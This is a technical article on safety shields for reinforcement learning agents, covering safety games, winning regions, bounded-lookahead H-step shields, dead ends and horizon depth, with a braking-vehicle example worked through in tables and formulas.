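# Shielding reinforcement learning agents with bounded lookahead

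## Shields, winning regions and the reason to look only a few steps ahead

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. A shield is a component between the agent and its environment that blocks or replaces actions judged unsafe. A classical shield is computed over every state the environment can be in, before the agent takes its first step. A shield with bounded lookahead skips this computation and examines only what can happen in the next few steps at each decision.

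Shields exist because reward alone does not produce safety. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that each family of methods offers. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no model of its environment, the entry is "none intrinsic". Exploration is part of the problem, because the agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them do damage. An agent can also remain unsafe after it gets good at the task. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield on slippery ground next to lava reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

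Roderick Bloem and co-authors proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which the AAAI conference published in 2018. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) also date the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018 in their review, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

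### Agent, policy and unsafe states

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ and a reward function $R$. At each step the agent observes the current state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$ and gives the agent a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

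That definition doesn't include safety, so the designer adds a safety specification that marks certain states as unsafe, meaning that the system must never enter them. A specification of this kind can also cover rules about sequences of states. For example, to express the rule "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", the designer can add a counter to the state that records how long the valve has been open. Breaking the rule then means entering an unsafe state.

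As a small example, an agent drives a vehicle towards a wall. The state consists of two whole numbers, the gap $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$, which runs from 0 to 5. At each step the agent changes $v$ by −1, 0 or +1 within these limits, and then $d$ falls by the new $v$. The vehicle has crashed if $d$ drops below 0, so the unsafe states are those with $d < 0$. The agent earns reward for every unit of distance it covers, which favours driving fast, so we need to know how late it can start braking without crashing.

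### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent decides, using the current state to give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen an action. It passes that action on if it is safe and substitutes a safe one otherwise.

The list is mathematically cleaner because deleting the unsafe actions from a Markov decision process leaves another Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm that converges on such processes still converges. If the shield has memory, the agent must observe that too. The agent's software must also accept a list. Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning have "masked" versions that do.

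Correction works with any agent, including one that has finished training. During training, however, it is unclear which action should get the reward when the shield overrides the agent, for example by braking when the agent asked to accelerate. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the action the agent asked for or crediting it with the reward that the substitute earned. In both cases the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed.

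Some evidence suggests that taking the shield off is hazardous. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielded agents did better during training in every setting. But in most experiments, the final policies learned with a shield led to more unsafe behaviour than those learned without one, even when the shield gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked action. The result comes from a single game, but the likely mechanism is general: an agent that never suffers the consequences of a bad action has less opportunity to learn to avoid it.

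### The safety game and its winning region

Either kind of shield has to identify which actions are safe, and looking one step ahead is not enough for that. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. They solve a safety game to work out how early it must do so.

The game has two players, the agent and the environment. The agent picks an action, the environment picks one of the outcomes that the action allows, and this repeats forever. The agent wins if the play never enters an unsafe state. Probabilities don't matter, because the environment may pick a one-in-a-million outcome as freely as a likely one. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone just west of a building in a south-west wind. In the part of the model they draw, the drone can fly north or east, and in either case the wind may carry it diagonally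 into the building. The drone has not hit anything yet, but none of its actions is certain to avoid a collision.

The winning region $W$ is the set of all states from which some strategy avoids unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. "Forever" sounds like something one could never finish checking, but for a finite set of states there is a simple procedure. Start with all safe states. Remove every state in which no action is certain to keep the agent inside the set. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the ones that just went, so repeat:

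$$W_0 = \{\text{all safe states}\}$$

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action at } s \text{ has all its outcomes in } W_i \,\}$$

The sets can only shrink, so with finitely many states the procedure must eventually reach a fixed point, a set from which another round would remove nothing. From every state in this set, the agent has an action that is certain to keep it in the set, so it can stay there forever. Any set of safe states in which the agent can remain survives every round intact, so the procedure never removes a state from which the agent could stay safe forever. This is why *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) characterises the winning region as the *greatest* fixed point of the removal step.

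The computation can also start from the unsafe states. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) adds layers around them, where layer $i$ holds the states from which the opponent can force a violation within $i$ steps. The winning region is the set of states outside all the layers. The states inside them, apart from the unsafe states themselves, are dead ends, where no violation has occurred yet but no strategy can avoid one forever.

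In the braking example, the environment has no choices, so the arithmetic is short. Braking is the safest action at any speed, so a state stays in the set after a round if braking leads to a state that is still in the set. The table gives the smallest gap that remains in the set at each speed.

| Speed $v$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
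| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

A fifth round removes no more states. The procedure has removed 20 in all, and the last was the state with the vehicle at full speed and a gap of 9.

For this example there is a shortcut, because the stopping distance has a formula. A vehicle at speed $v$ that brakes at every step moves at speeds $v-1$, $v-2$ and so on down to 0, and covers

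$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 + 0 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

If the gap is at least this long, full braking (a simple case of a backup policy, a fixed and trusted way of reaching safety) stops the vehicle in time. If the gap is shorter, nothing helps, since no other sequence of actions gives a lower speed at any step and so none covers less ground. The winning region is therefore

$$d \ge \frac{v(v-1)}{2},$$

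which agrees with the last column of the table. As a check, braking once from a state in the region leaves a gap of at least $v(v-1)/2 - (v-1) = (v-1)(v-2)/2$, exactly what the lower speed requires.

### From the winning region to a global shield

Once the winning region $W$ is known, the shield is simple. It allows an action if every outcome of that action lies in $W$, and blocks it otherwise. A shield that uses the whole winning region is called a global shield. If the vehicle is at speed 4 and 14 units from the wall, accelerating would bring it to speed 5 with a gap of 9. It would need a gap of 10 to stop, so the shield blocks the action. Holding the speed would leave a gap of 10 when the vehicle needs only 6, so the shield allows it.

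Such a shield also interferes as little as possible. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) states the classical result that the strategy allowing every action that leads into $W$ is maximally permissive, meaning it includes every play that any winning strategy could produce. A stricter shield would block some harmless actions, while a laxer one would let the agent leave $W$ and enter states from which it can't guarantee safety.

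Alshiekh and colleagues work through a less obvious case, a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, outflow may be zero, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Their shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow from 94 litres would bring the tank to 100. The limit of 93 comes from solving a game with 602 states rather than from the specification, and computing the shield took less than a second.

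### Why not always compute the whole region

*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives a running time for the procedure that is proportional to the number of transitions in the game. This is hard to improve on, because the algorithm has to read the transitions anyway, but it is still a problem when the game is very large.

To compute a shield, someone must supply a model of what every action can lead to in every state, including states the agent may never visit. Alshiekh and colleagues accept a coarse abstraction, provided that it allows for everything the real environment might do, but they still name the need for a model as the main downside of their method. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the guarantee does not cover it.

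The number of states is also a problem. A state is a combination of values of all the state variables, so $n$ variables with $k$ values each give $k^n$ states. The braking vehicle on a road of 100 units has 101 possible gaps and 6 speeds, or 606 safe states. Adding a second vehicle, with as many values for its own position and speed, gives 606², or about 367,000, combinations. Four vehicles give about 135 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, so a procedure that is linear in the number of states struggles at around four vehicles in a toy problem.

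A designer can limit this growth by dropping variables that are irrelevant to safety or by merging similar states. Sometimes that is enough, and global shields are still in use. For example, the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates a model of a small grid world and computes the risk of every state-action pair in advance. But merging states makes the model less exact, and Könighofer and colleagues warned in 2022 that coarse approximations can make a shield too restrictive, which keeps the agent from exploring properly and finding its best policy.

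### Starting from the current state

Most of those 135 billion combinations will never occur in any one drive. From the vehicles' current positions and speeds, only a limited number of states can be reached within a few steps, and bounded lookahead considers only these states. At each decision, the shield starts from the current state, computes what can follow each available action over the next $H$ steps, and blocks the actions after which it finds no safe way to continue for that long. The lookahead horizon $H$ counts the action under test as the first step.

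To look ahead, the shield needs to know the current state and have a way to generate what comes next. A simulator is enough if the shield can reset it to the current state repeatedly, because the shield has to try one action, follow its consequences, then go back and try another, which is impossible with a real vehicle. Nobody has to write down or even understand the simulator's rules. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) built a shield for Atari games with access only to the emulator that runs them. But if the environment can respond to an action in several ways, the simulator must be able to produce each response on demand, since a few random trials could miss the one that leads to a crash.

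The alternative is a local model, which describes only the transitions around the current state. For example, while the snake in the game Snake is on its way to a junction, an online shield builds and analyses a small Markov decision process for each action available there, covering the next few steps. The shield needs no table of the whole game, and the approach also suits environments that change or that the designer did not know in advance.

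Bounded lookahead still requires a model, but the shield needs less of it at a time. In the braking example, with three actions per step and a horizon of 3, the shield examines at most 27 action sequences, whether the road is 100 units long or 100,000. It does not check what happens after the third step.

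## What a check of the next H steps proves

A lookahead shield searches for a "safe way to continue." That phrase can mean several things, and which actions the shield blocks depends on the meaning used.

The definition is easiest to state for a deterministic environment, where each action has only one outcome. Write $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the current state $s_0$, an action $a_1$ is *H-safe* if the agent could follow it with some actions $a_2, \dots, a_H$ such that all the states

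$$s_1 = f(s_0,a_1),\quad s_2 = f(s_1,a_2),\quad \dots,\quad s_H = f(s_{H-1},a_H)$$

are safe. Take the braking vehicle again, at speed 4 and 14 units from the wall. If it accelerates, it reaches speed 5 with a gap of 9. Braking from then on leaves gaps of 5, 2 and 0, so accelerating is 4-safe. The next step covers one more unit and hits the wall. Since braking covers the least ground, accelerating is not 5-safe.

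If the environment can respond in several ways, one list of actions may not be enough. Suppose a cyclist ahead may swerve left or right, and the vehicle has to go the other way. Neither "go left" nor "go right" works as a fixed plan, but the vehicle is fine if it can wait and see. The definition therefore lets the agent observe each outcome before it picks its next action. Writing $T(s,a)$ for the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$, the action $a_1$ is H-safe if

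$$\forall s_1 \in T(s_0,a_1)\;\; \exists a_2\;\; \forall s_2 \in T(s_1,a_2)\;\; \dots\;\; \exists a_H\;\; \forall s_H \in T(s_{H-1},a_H):\;\; s_1,\dots,s_H \text{ are all safe.}$$

Here $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is some". The formula means that the agent has a reply to whatever the environment does, for as long as the lookahead lasts. As in the safety game, an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one. A shield can instead use a probability threshold. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for $h$ steps with at least a chosen probability.

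The order of moves in the check has to match the real system. *GenSys* (Samuel, D'Souza and Komondoor, 2021), a tool for solving safety games with infinitely many states, has the controller move first, while another tool, JSyn-VG, has the environment move first. Moving second is an advantage, so a shield that wrongly assumes the agent moves second within each step can allow actions that are not H-safe.

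### Every continuation, or the agent's own

H-safety requires *some* safe continuation. It is easy to confuse with the much stricter condition that *every* continuation is safe, or with the condition that the agent stays safe if it takes the action and then follows its current policy.

A small example shows how the three differ. A robot stands at a junction of four corridors. Each corridor leads to a fork where the robot must turn left or right, and some of the turns lead into an open stairwell. The lookahead horizon is 2, and the robot's current policy always turns left.

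| Corridor | Left turn | Right turn | Some continuation is safe | The robot's own policy stays safe | Every continuation is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | safe | safe | yes | yes | yes |
| East | safe | stairwell | yes | yes | no |
| South | stairwell | safe | yes | no | no |
| West | stairwell | stairwell | no | no | no |

H-safety allows three corridors, the test of the robot's own policy allows two, and the test of every continuation allows one.

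Requiring every continuation to be safe can rule out every action. Suppose the vehicle is parked 2 units from the wall and $H$ is 3. Staying parked for one step fails the test, because the vehicle could then accelerate twice, cover 1 and then 2 units, and crash. Every other action fails too, even though the vehicle could safely stay parked forever. But if an action does pass, the agent can safely act without a shield for the rest of the $H$ steps. H-safety doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that a safe route exists, not that the agent will take it. In the random setting, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) mentions a similar assumption of worst-case later decisions as a more conservative alternative to its own measure.

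In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) test the agent's own policy by simulating futures in which the agent keeps following it. They estimate the probability that the agent stays safe for $n$ steps and hand control to a backup policy if the estimate is too low. This is a good way to predict whether the agent will become unsafe without intervention, but the result depends on the agent's policy as well as the environment, so it can change during training even though the environment has not. In the south corridor, the test would stop the robot at the junction, when a shield could let it go ahead and correct its turn at the fork. The test can also save computation in a deterministic environment, because if the agent's own path stays safe, the shield has found a safe continuation and can stop searching.

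Papers use the term "bounded safety" for different conditions. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) calls a policy H-bounded safe if it always picks an action that starts some safe trajectory, wherever one exists. Where none exists, any action satisfies the definition, so an H-bounded safe policy may still be about to crash. Goodall and Belardinelli use the same term for the agent's own future, and the Atari paper by Giacobbe and colleagues describes its shield in one place by all continuations and in another by some continuation. Papers also count steps differently. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, $H$ is the number of states including the current one, so a bound of 5 covers only 4 actions, whereas the $n$ in Goodall and Belardinelli's definition counts transitions.

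### The nested sets

Whether an action is H-safe depends on how long the agent can stay safe after each possible outcome of the action. Let $W_k$ be the set of states from which some strategy avoids unsafe states for $k$ steps, whatever the environment does. The starting state must be safe too, so $W_0$ is the set of all safe states.

After $k$ rounds of the removal procedure for the winning region, the remaining states are exactly those in $W_k$, as Samuel and colleagues prove by induction. Before the first round, all safe states remain, which is $W_0$. Now suppose the claim holds after $k$ rounds. A state remains after the next round if it has an action whose outcomes all lie in $W_k$. The agent can take that action and then stay safe for $k$ more steps, or $k+1$ steps in total. If a state is removed, every action has at least one outcome outside $W_k$. The environment can pick that outcome,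 and the agent then can't stay safe for the remaining $k$ steps. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) calls the states that remain after one such round the "controllable predecessors" of the set.

A strategy that keeps the agent safe for $k+1$ steps also keeps it safe for $k$. A strategy that keeps it safe forever does so for any number of steps. The sets are therefore nested, with the winning region $W$ inside all of them:

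$$W_0 \supseteq W_1 \supseteq W_2 \supseteq \dots \supseteq W.$$

Each column of the earlier braking-vehicle table describes one of these sets. At speed 5, the smallest gap is 9 in $W_3$ and 10 in $W_4$, so the state with speed 5 and a gap of 9 is in $W_3$ but not in $W_4$.

The agent can't necessarily remain in $W_k$, as it can in the winning region. Membership of $W_k$ guarantees only that some action leads into $W_{k-1}$. For example, a vehicle at speed 5 with a gap of 9 is in $W_3$, but its best action is to brake, which leads to speed 4 and a gap of 5. That state is in $W_2$ but not in $W_3$. The same problem arises in control theory for systems with continuous states. Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, point out that the usual iteration shrinks toward the largest set in which a controller can keep the system, and that the intermediate sets lack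 this property.

$W_k$ can be much larger than $W$ even when $k$ is large. In one game that Samuel and colleagues solve, Cinderella looks after five buckets in a circle. Each round, she empties two adjacent buckets, and her stepmother then pours in one unit of water, divided among the buckets in any way. Cinderella loses if a bucket overflows. With a capacity of 2 units she can win, and the tool finds the winning region in 3 iterations. With a capacity only $10^{-20}$ units lower, no state is winning, but the tool needs 69 iterations to establish this, so $W_k$ must have stayed non-empty for more than 60 rounds. Starting with empty buckets, Cinderella can prevent an overflow for that long, even though a good opponent will eventually beat her.

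In a finite system, the sets $W_k$ eventually stop shrinking and equal $W$. With infinitely many states or actions, they may never do so. Suppose an agent has to name a whole number $n$, after which it is safe for exactly $n$ steps and then crashes. It can stay safe for any given number of steps by naming a large enough $n$, so the starting state belongs to every $W_k$. But every choice eventually leads to a crash, so no finite horizon gives the same answers as the winning region. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite Time Reachability*, constructed more elaborate counterexamples and showed that a compactness condition rules them out.

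### Comparison with the global shield

The action under test uses up one of the $H$ steps, so its outcomes have to allow $H-1$ more. This puts the two shields in nearly the same form:

- The global shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if $T(s,a) \subseteq W$.
- The H-step shield allows it if $T(s,a) \subseteq W_{H-1}$.

The plain H-step shield is never stricter than the global shield. If the global shield allows an action, all of that action's outcomes lie in $W$. Since $W$ lies inside $W_{H-1}$, the outcomes also lie in $W_{H-1}$, so the H-step shield allows the action too.

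The reverse is not always true, because $W_{H-1}$ may contain states outside $W$. If all of an action's possible outcomes are in $W_{H-1}$ but at least one is outside $W$, the H-step shield allows the action and the global shield blocks it.

Lengthening the horizon replaces $W_{H-1}$ with $W_H$, which is the same set or a smaller one. An action that fails the shorter check also fails the longer one, so a longer horizon can remove allowed actions but not add any. In the braking example, the smallest gap at which the shield lets the vehicle accelerate from speed 4 to speed 5 rises with the horizon as follows.

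| Shield | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| $H = 1$ | 5 |
| $H = 2$ | 9 |
| $H = 3$ | 12 |
| $H = 4$ | 14 |
| $H = 5$ or more | 15 |
| Global | 15 |

With $H = 1$, the vehicle may accelerate to full speed and end up right against the wall. Probabilistic logic shielding, which needs no complete model of the environment, also typically looks only one or a few steps ahead, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026).

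The H-step shield blocks an action only if the environment can force a violation within $H$ steps, so every block is justified and would remain under a longer lookahead. However, a longer lookahead might also block some of the actions that the H-step shield permits.

None of this holds for the stricter conditions. The global shield lets the vehicle stay parked 2 units from the wall, but the test of every continuation does not. If the robot could drive on safely forever after turning right, the global shield would also let it enter the south corridor, which the test of the robot's own policy forbids.

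### The guarantee and its assumptions

When the $H$-step shield allows an action, it has proved that some strategy starting with that action avoids unsafe states for the next $H$ steps, whatever the environment does.

Only the first of the $H$ steps is certain to be safe whatever the agent does next. The others are guaranteed to be safe only if the agent or the shield follows the strategy that the check found. A shield that stored this strategy could carry it out for the remaining $H-1$ steps. If the shield instead returns control to the agent and checks again at the next decision, there may be no H-safe action left. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* makes the same reservation about its finite-horizon values, which "carry only guarantees for the next steps".

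Even this limited guarantee assumes that the model is exact. At speed 3 with a gap of 3, the vehicle can just stop in time. If the road is wet and the first attempt to brake has no effect, it covers 3 units, then at least 2 more, and crashes. A model that omits wet roads would count this state as safe. A model that includes impossible outcomes is less dangerous, but it can make the shield block harmless actions. The H-step shield is never stricter than a global shield computed from the same model, but it can be stricter than one computed from a more accurate model.

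The shield also needs the true current state, which Bertsekas assumes it has. If the vehicle at speed 4 is 14 units from the wall but its sensor reads 15, a shield with $H = 5$ lets it accelerate, and braking can then no longer prevent a crash. If the sensor only narrows the state to several candidates, the shield has to find one strategy that depends only on its observations and works for every candidate.

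The state has to include whatever the safety rule depends on, as with the counter for the valve. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies rules about speed, acceleration and higher derivatives, and proves that a shield enforcing a rule about the $k$-th derivative needs to remember $k$ positions, counting the current one. A limit on acceleration therefore requires two positions, which carry the same information as the gap and the speed in the braking example.

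Finally, the check has to finish before the agent must act. Giacobbe and colleagues note that with $n$ actions available in each state, there can be up to $n^H$ paths to examine, even in a deterministic environment. If the search is interrupted after it has found a complete safe strategy for $H$ steps (in a deterministic environment, a single safe path is enough), the action is still proven H-safe. If it has found no such strategy, the action may or may not be H-safe, and the designer has to decide in advance which the shield should assume.

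## Dead ends that the lookahead cannot see

An H-step shield can guarantee that an agent stays safe forever only if the agent always has an H-safe action available. An H-safe action never leads straight into an unsafe state, so an agent that takes one at every step never enters an unsafe state.

This is true, but it assumes that the agent has an H-safe action at every step. An action that passes the check is only guaranteed to lead into $W_{H-1}$. For some action to pass at the next step, the agent must be in $W_H$, which may be smaller. The global shield avoids this problem because the agent can always stay in the winning region. Control engineers call the missing property recursive feasibility, meaning that if some action passes the check now, some action will pass at every later step.

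Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the problem with a robot in a grid world that contains two vats of acid. With a lookahead of 2 squares, the robot can avoid the first vat, but the second is at the end of a conveyor belt. The robot may step onto the belt because standing there is harmless and the acid is beyond the lookahead. The shield checks that the states at the last step of the lookahead, called the frontier, are not themselves unsafe, but it doesn't check what comes after them.

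### A run from (14, 5)

The state $(d,v)$ denotes a gap of $d$ and a speed of $v$. The braking vehicle starts at (14, 5). If it brakes, it reaches (10, 4), where it needs a gap of only 6 to stop. If it keeps its speed, it reaches (9, 5), where it needs a gap of 10, so this state is a dead end. Braking at every step from there delays the crash longest, taking the vehicle through (5, 4), (2, 3) and (0, 2) to (−1, 1). The table lists the actions that pass the check in each state.

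| State | Steps to the crash, at best | $H=3$ | $H=4$ | $H=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 5) | can avoid it | brake, keep speed | brake, keep speed | brake |
| (9, 5) | 4 | brake | none | not reached |
| (5, 4) | 3 | none | none | not reached |
| (2, 3) | 2 | none | none | not reached |
| (0, 2) | 1 | none | none | not reached |

When the agent asks to keep its speed at (14, 5), the shield with $H=3$ finds the path (9, 5), (5, 4), (2, 3) and allows the action. With $H=4$ the path also includes (0, 2), where the vehicle is against the wall and still moving but has not crashed, so the shield still allows the action. With $H=5$ the lookahead reaches the crash, and the shield blocks the action.

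With $H=4$, no action passes the shield as soon as the vehicle reaches (9, 5), one step after the decision that mattered. With $H=3$, at least one action still passes there, and the first state where none does is (5, 4), three steps before the crash.

A plain lookahead shield would fail in the same way on the next drive because it keeps no record of where it failed. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, describe their robot as "forever doomed" to fall into the acid during exploration for this reason. They add a safety critic, a learned function that estimates future safety cost, so that the robot can learn that the belt's squares are dangerous.

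If the model is exact, the shield can also record dead ends without error. Once no action passes at (5, 4), that state is a proven dead end, and the shield can add it to the unsafe states. It can then add (9, 5), whose only passing action led there. On the next drive, even the shield with $H=3$ would block keeping the speed at (14, 5). But the record helps only when the same states come up again, which is unlikely with billions of possible states.

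### Depth and the horizon

The depth of a dead end is the largest number of steps the agent can take, up to and including the violation. If the environment has choices, the definition assumes the worst ones for the agent. The dead end (9, 5) has depth 4.

The removal procedure for the winning region already computes these depths. A dead end of depth $k$ lies in $W_{k-1}$ but not in $W_k$, so the procedure removes it in round $k$. In the braking example, the four rounds remove 10, 6, 3 and 1 states, and (9, 5) is the only dead end of depth 4.

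Let $D$ be the greatest depth of any dead end. Then the following holds:

> If $H \ge D+1$, the H-step shield allows exactly the same actions as the global shield.

The H-step shield allows every action that the global shield allows, which gives one half of the proof. For the other half, suppose the H-step shield allows an action. All the action's outcomes lie in $W_{H-1}$, and since $H-1 \ge D$, they also lie in $W_D$. A dead end can't be in $W_D$, because the agent could then stay safe from there for $D$ steps, which would delay the violation beyond the greatest depth. The outcomes are therefore neither unsafe states nor dead ends, so they all lie in $W$ and the global shield allows the action too.

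The extra 1 accounts for the step that the tested action takes. In the braking example, $D=4$. With $H=4$, the crash after (9, 5) comes at step 5, one step beyond the frontier. With $H=5$, the two shields agree in every state.

If the agent starts in the winning region, $D$ only has to cover the dead ends that a single action can lead to from that region. It doesn't have to cover dead ends that the agent could reach only through other dead ends, because the shield never lets the agent into the first one.

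### Limits on the depth

With finitely many states, there is always a greatest depth, and it can't exceed the number of dead ends, because each round of the removal procedure removes at least one state or the procedure stops. In a deterministic environment, the bound also follows more directly. An agent that put off a violation for more steps than there are dead ends would have to visit one of them twice. It could then repeat the loop forever, so that state would not be a dead end.

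This limit can't be improved in general. On a conveyor belt of 1,000 squares that the robot can't leave, every square is a dead end, and the first has depth 1,000.

But this bound is rarely useful, because counting the dead ends requires computing the winning region, which bounded lookahead was meant to avoid. Counting all the safe states instead is easy but gives a far larger number. The braking vehicle on a road of 100 units has 606 safe states, which would give a horizon of 607 when 5 is enough. In the Atari games that Giacobbe and colleagues studied, the 128 bytes of memory alone could take $2^{1024}$ values, or about $10^{308}$.

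Knowledge of the system usually gives a better limit. In the braking example, a vehicle at speed $v$ that will crash despite full braking does so within $v-1$ steps, because after that it has stopped. A top speed of 5 therefore limits the depth to 4, however long the road is.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) base their method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* on a limit to how deep dead ends can be. They study deterministic environments and call a state irrecoverable if it isn't a violation itself but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. In such environments, this is the same as a dead end. They assume that no dead end is deeper than some number $H^*$, meaning that a violation follows within $H^*$ steps of entering any irrecoverable state.

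They remark, without proving it, that a perfect planner that looks $H$ steps ahead can then avoid irrecoverable states as well as violations. The result above proves this and shows that $H$ must be at least $H^*+1$ if it includes the action under test. Thomas and colleagues similarly advise a horizon longer than $H^*$, but they treat $H^*$ as unknown. In experiments with simulated walking and running robots, they tried horizons of 5 and 10 and kept 10 because it worked slightly better.

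Their algorithm doesn't block actions. It trains the agent in a modified problem where a violation is permanent and brings a reward of $-C$ at every step from then on. The depth matters here too, because the agent discounts a penalty that arrives late. To make every safe action worth more than every action that leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state, they require

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

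where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty has to exceed about 0.11 if $H^*$ is 10, but about 151 if $H^*$ is 500.

### Inevitable collisions in robotics

Roboticists have had a name for dead ends since at least 2004, when Fraichard and Asama published *Inevitable collision states*. They define an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually collides with an obstacle, no matter what trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move. It also includes states in which the robot is already colliding, so if collisions are the only unsafe states, the inevitable collision states consist of the unsafe states and the dead ends.

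Some robotics papers call all of these states "unsafe". *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, uses a value function whose sign at each state shows whether the robot can still avoid a collision. The function can also account for worst-case obstacle motion, as the safety game does.

An agent can be trapped without being in a dead end in this sense. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) considers a car in an alley that it can't back out of. The car can still avoid a collision by stopping and staying where it is. A small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors can't stop in the air, so it may have many safe turns ahead of it and still no way to avoid eventually hitting a wall. The inevitable collision states then include the whole inside of the cave, as well as any approach from which the plane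 can no longer turn away. A lookahead of a few seconds at the entrance would not detect this collision.

Other moving objects can make dead ends even deeper. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, considers a robot on a line with an approaching object. If the latest possible collision falls after the end of the lookahead, slowing down looks safe, and the robot may move to a position from which it can't escape. He accepts a finite horizon that covers the robot's stopping time if nothing else moves, but asks for an infinite one when other objects move, because the collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future.

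For example, suppose a lorry that can't brake follows the vehicle at 6 units per step on a single-lane road with no exits. The vehicle's top speed is 5, so the lorry gains at least 1 unit per step. If the lorry starts 100 units behind, the vehicle can delay the crash for at most about 100 steps, or about 1,000 steps if the lorry starts 1,000 units behind. Each of these dead ends has a finite depth, but on an endless road the depth has no upper limit, so no finite horizon is long enough for all of them.

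Fraichard also examined collision avoidance methods used on working robots. One of them steered an automated wheelchair through the concourse of the central station in Ulm. It took the speed of moving objects into account but ignored any collision beyond a set horizon. Neither the wheelchair nor the museum-guide robots he looked at had noticeable problems with collisions. He offered what he called a provocative conjecture, that the people around the robots had avoided them. He didn't test this, but if he was right, a good record among attentive people is weak evidence that the horizon was long enough.

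Another solution is to restrict where the lookahead may end. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) describes a shield that looks one step ahead and requires the next state to lie in a feasible set. If every state in that set has an action that keeps the aircraft in the set, one step is enough. Terminal safe sets are based on the same idea.

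### When no action passes

A shield whose horizon is too short needs a rule for what to do when it has blocked every action. The Atari shield of Giacobbe and colleagues returns control to the agent's original policy. This is simple, but it removes the shield's influence just when the agent is in danger. If control returns to the agent at (5, 4) and the agent accelerates, the vehicle reaches (0, 5) and hits the wall one step later at full speed.

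A second possibility is to take the least risky action. The online shield of Könighofer and colleagues computes for each action $a$ the lowest probability $p(a)$ of a violation within the horizon, assuming that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. It allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot p(a) \le \min_{a'} p(a'),$$

where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk available. With $\delta = 1$, only the safest actions remain. The rule never blocks the safest action, so the agent always has something to do. The designer can also set a fixed limit on the risk, in which case the shield falls back on the safest action if none is within the limit.

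This works well when the actions differ in risk, but in a deterministic dead end they may not. At (5, 4) with $H=3$, every action leads to a crash within three steps, so every action has a risk of 1 and the rule lets the vehicle accelerate even with $\delta = 1$. A designer could break the tie by choosing the action that delays the violation longest.

The shield can do this without further search if it stores the last safe path it found. Suppose the environment is deterministic, some action passed at the previous step, and no action passes now. The previous check found a path of $H$ safe states, and the agent has just entered the first of them. If it follows the rest of the path, it stays safe for $H-1$ more steps, and the violation comes at step $H$. No other path does better, because if a path were safe for $H$ more steps, its first action would have passed.

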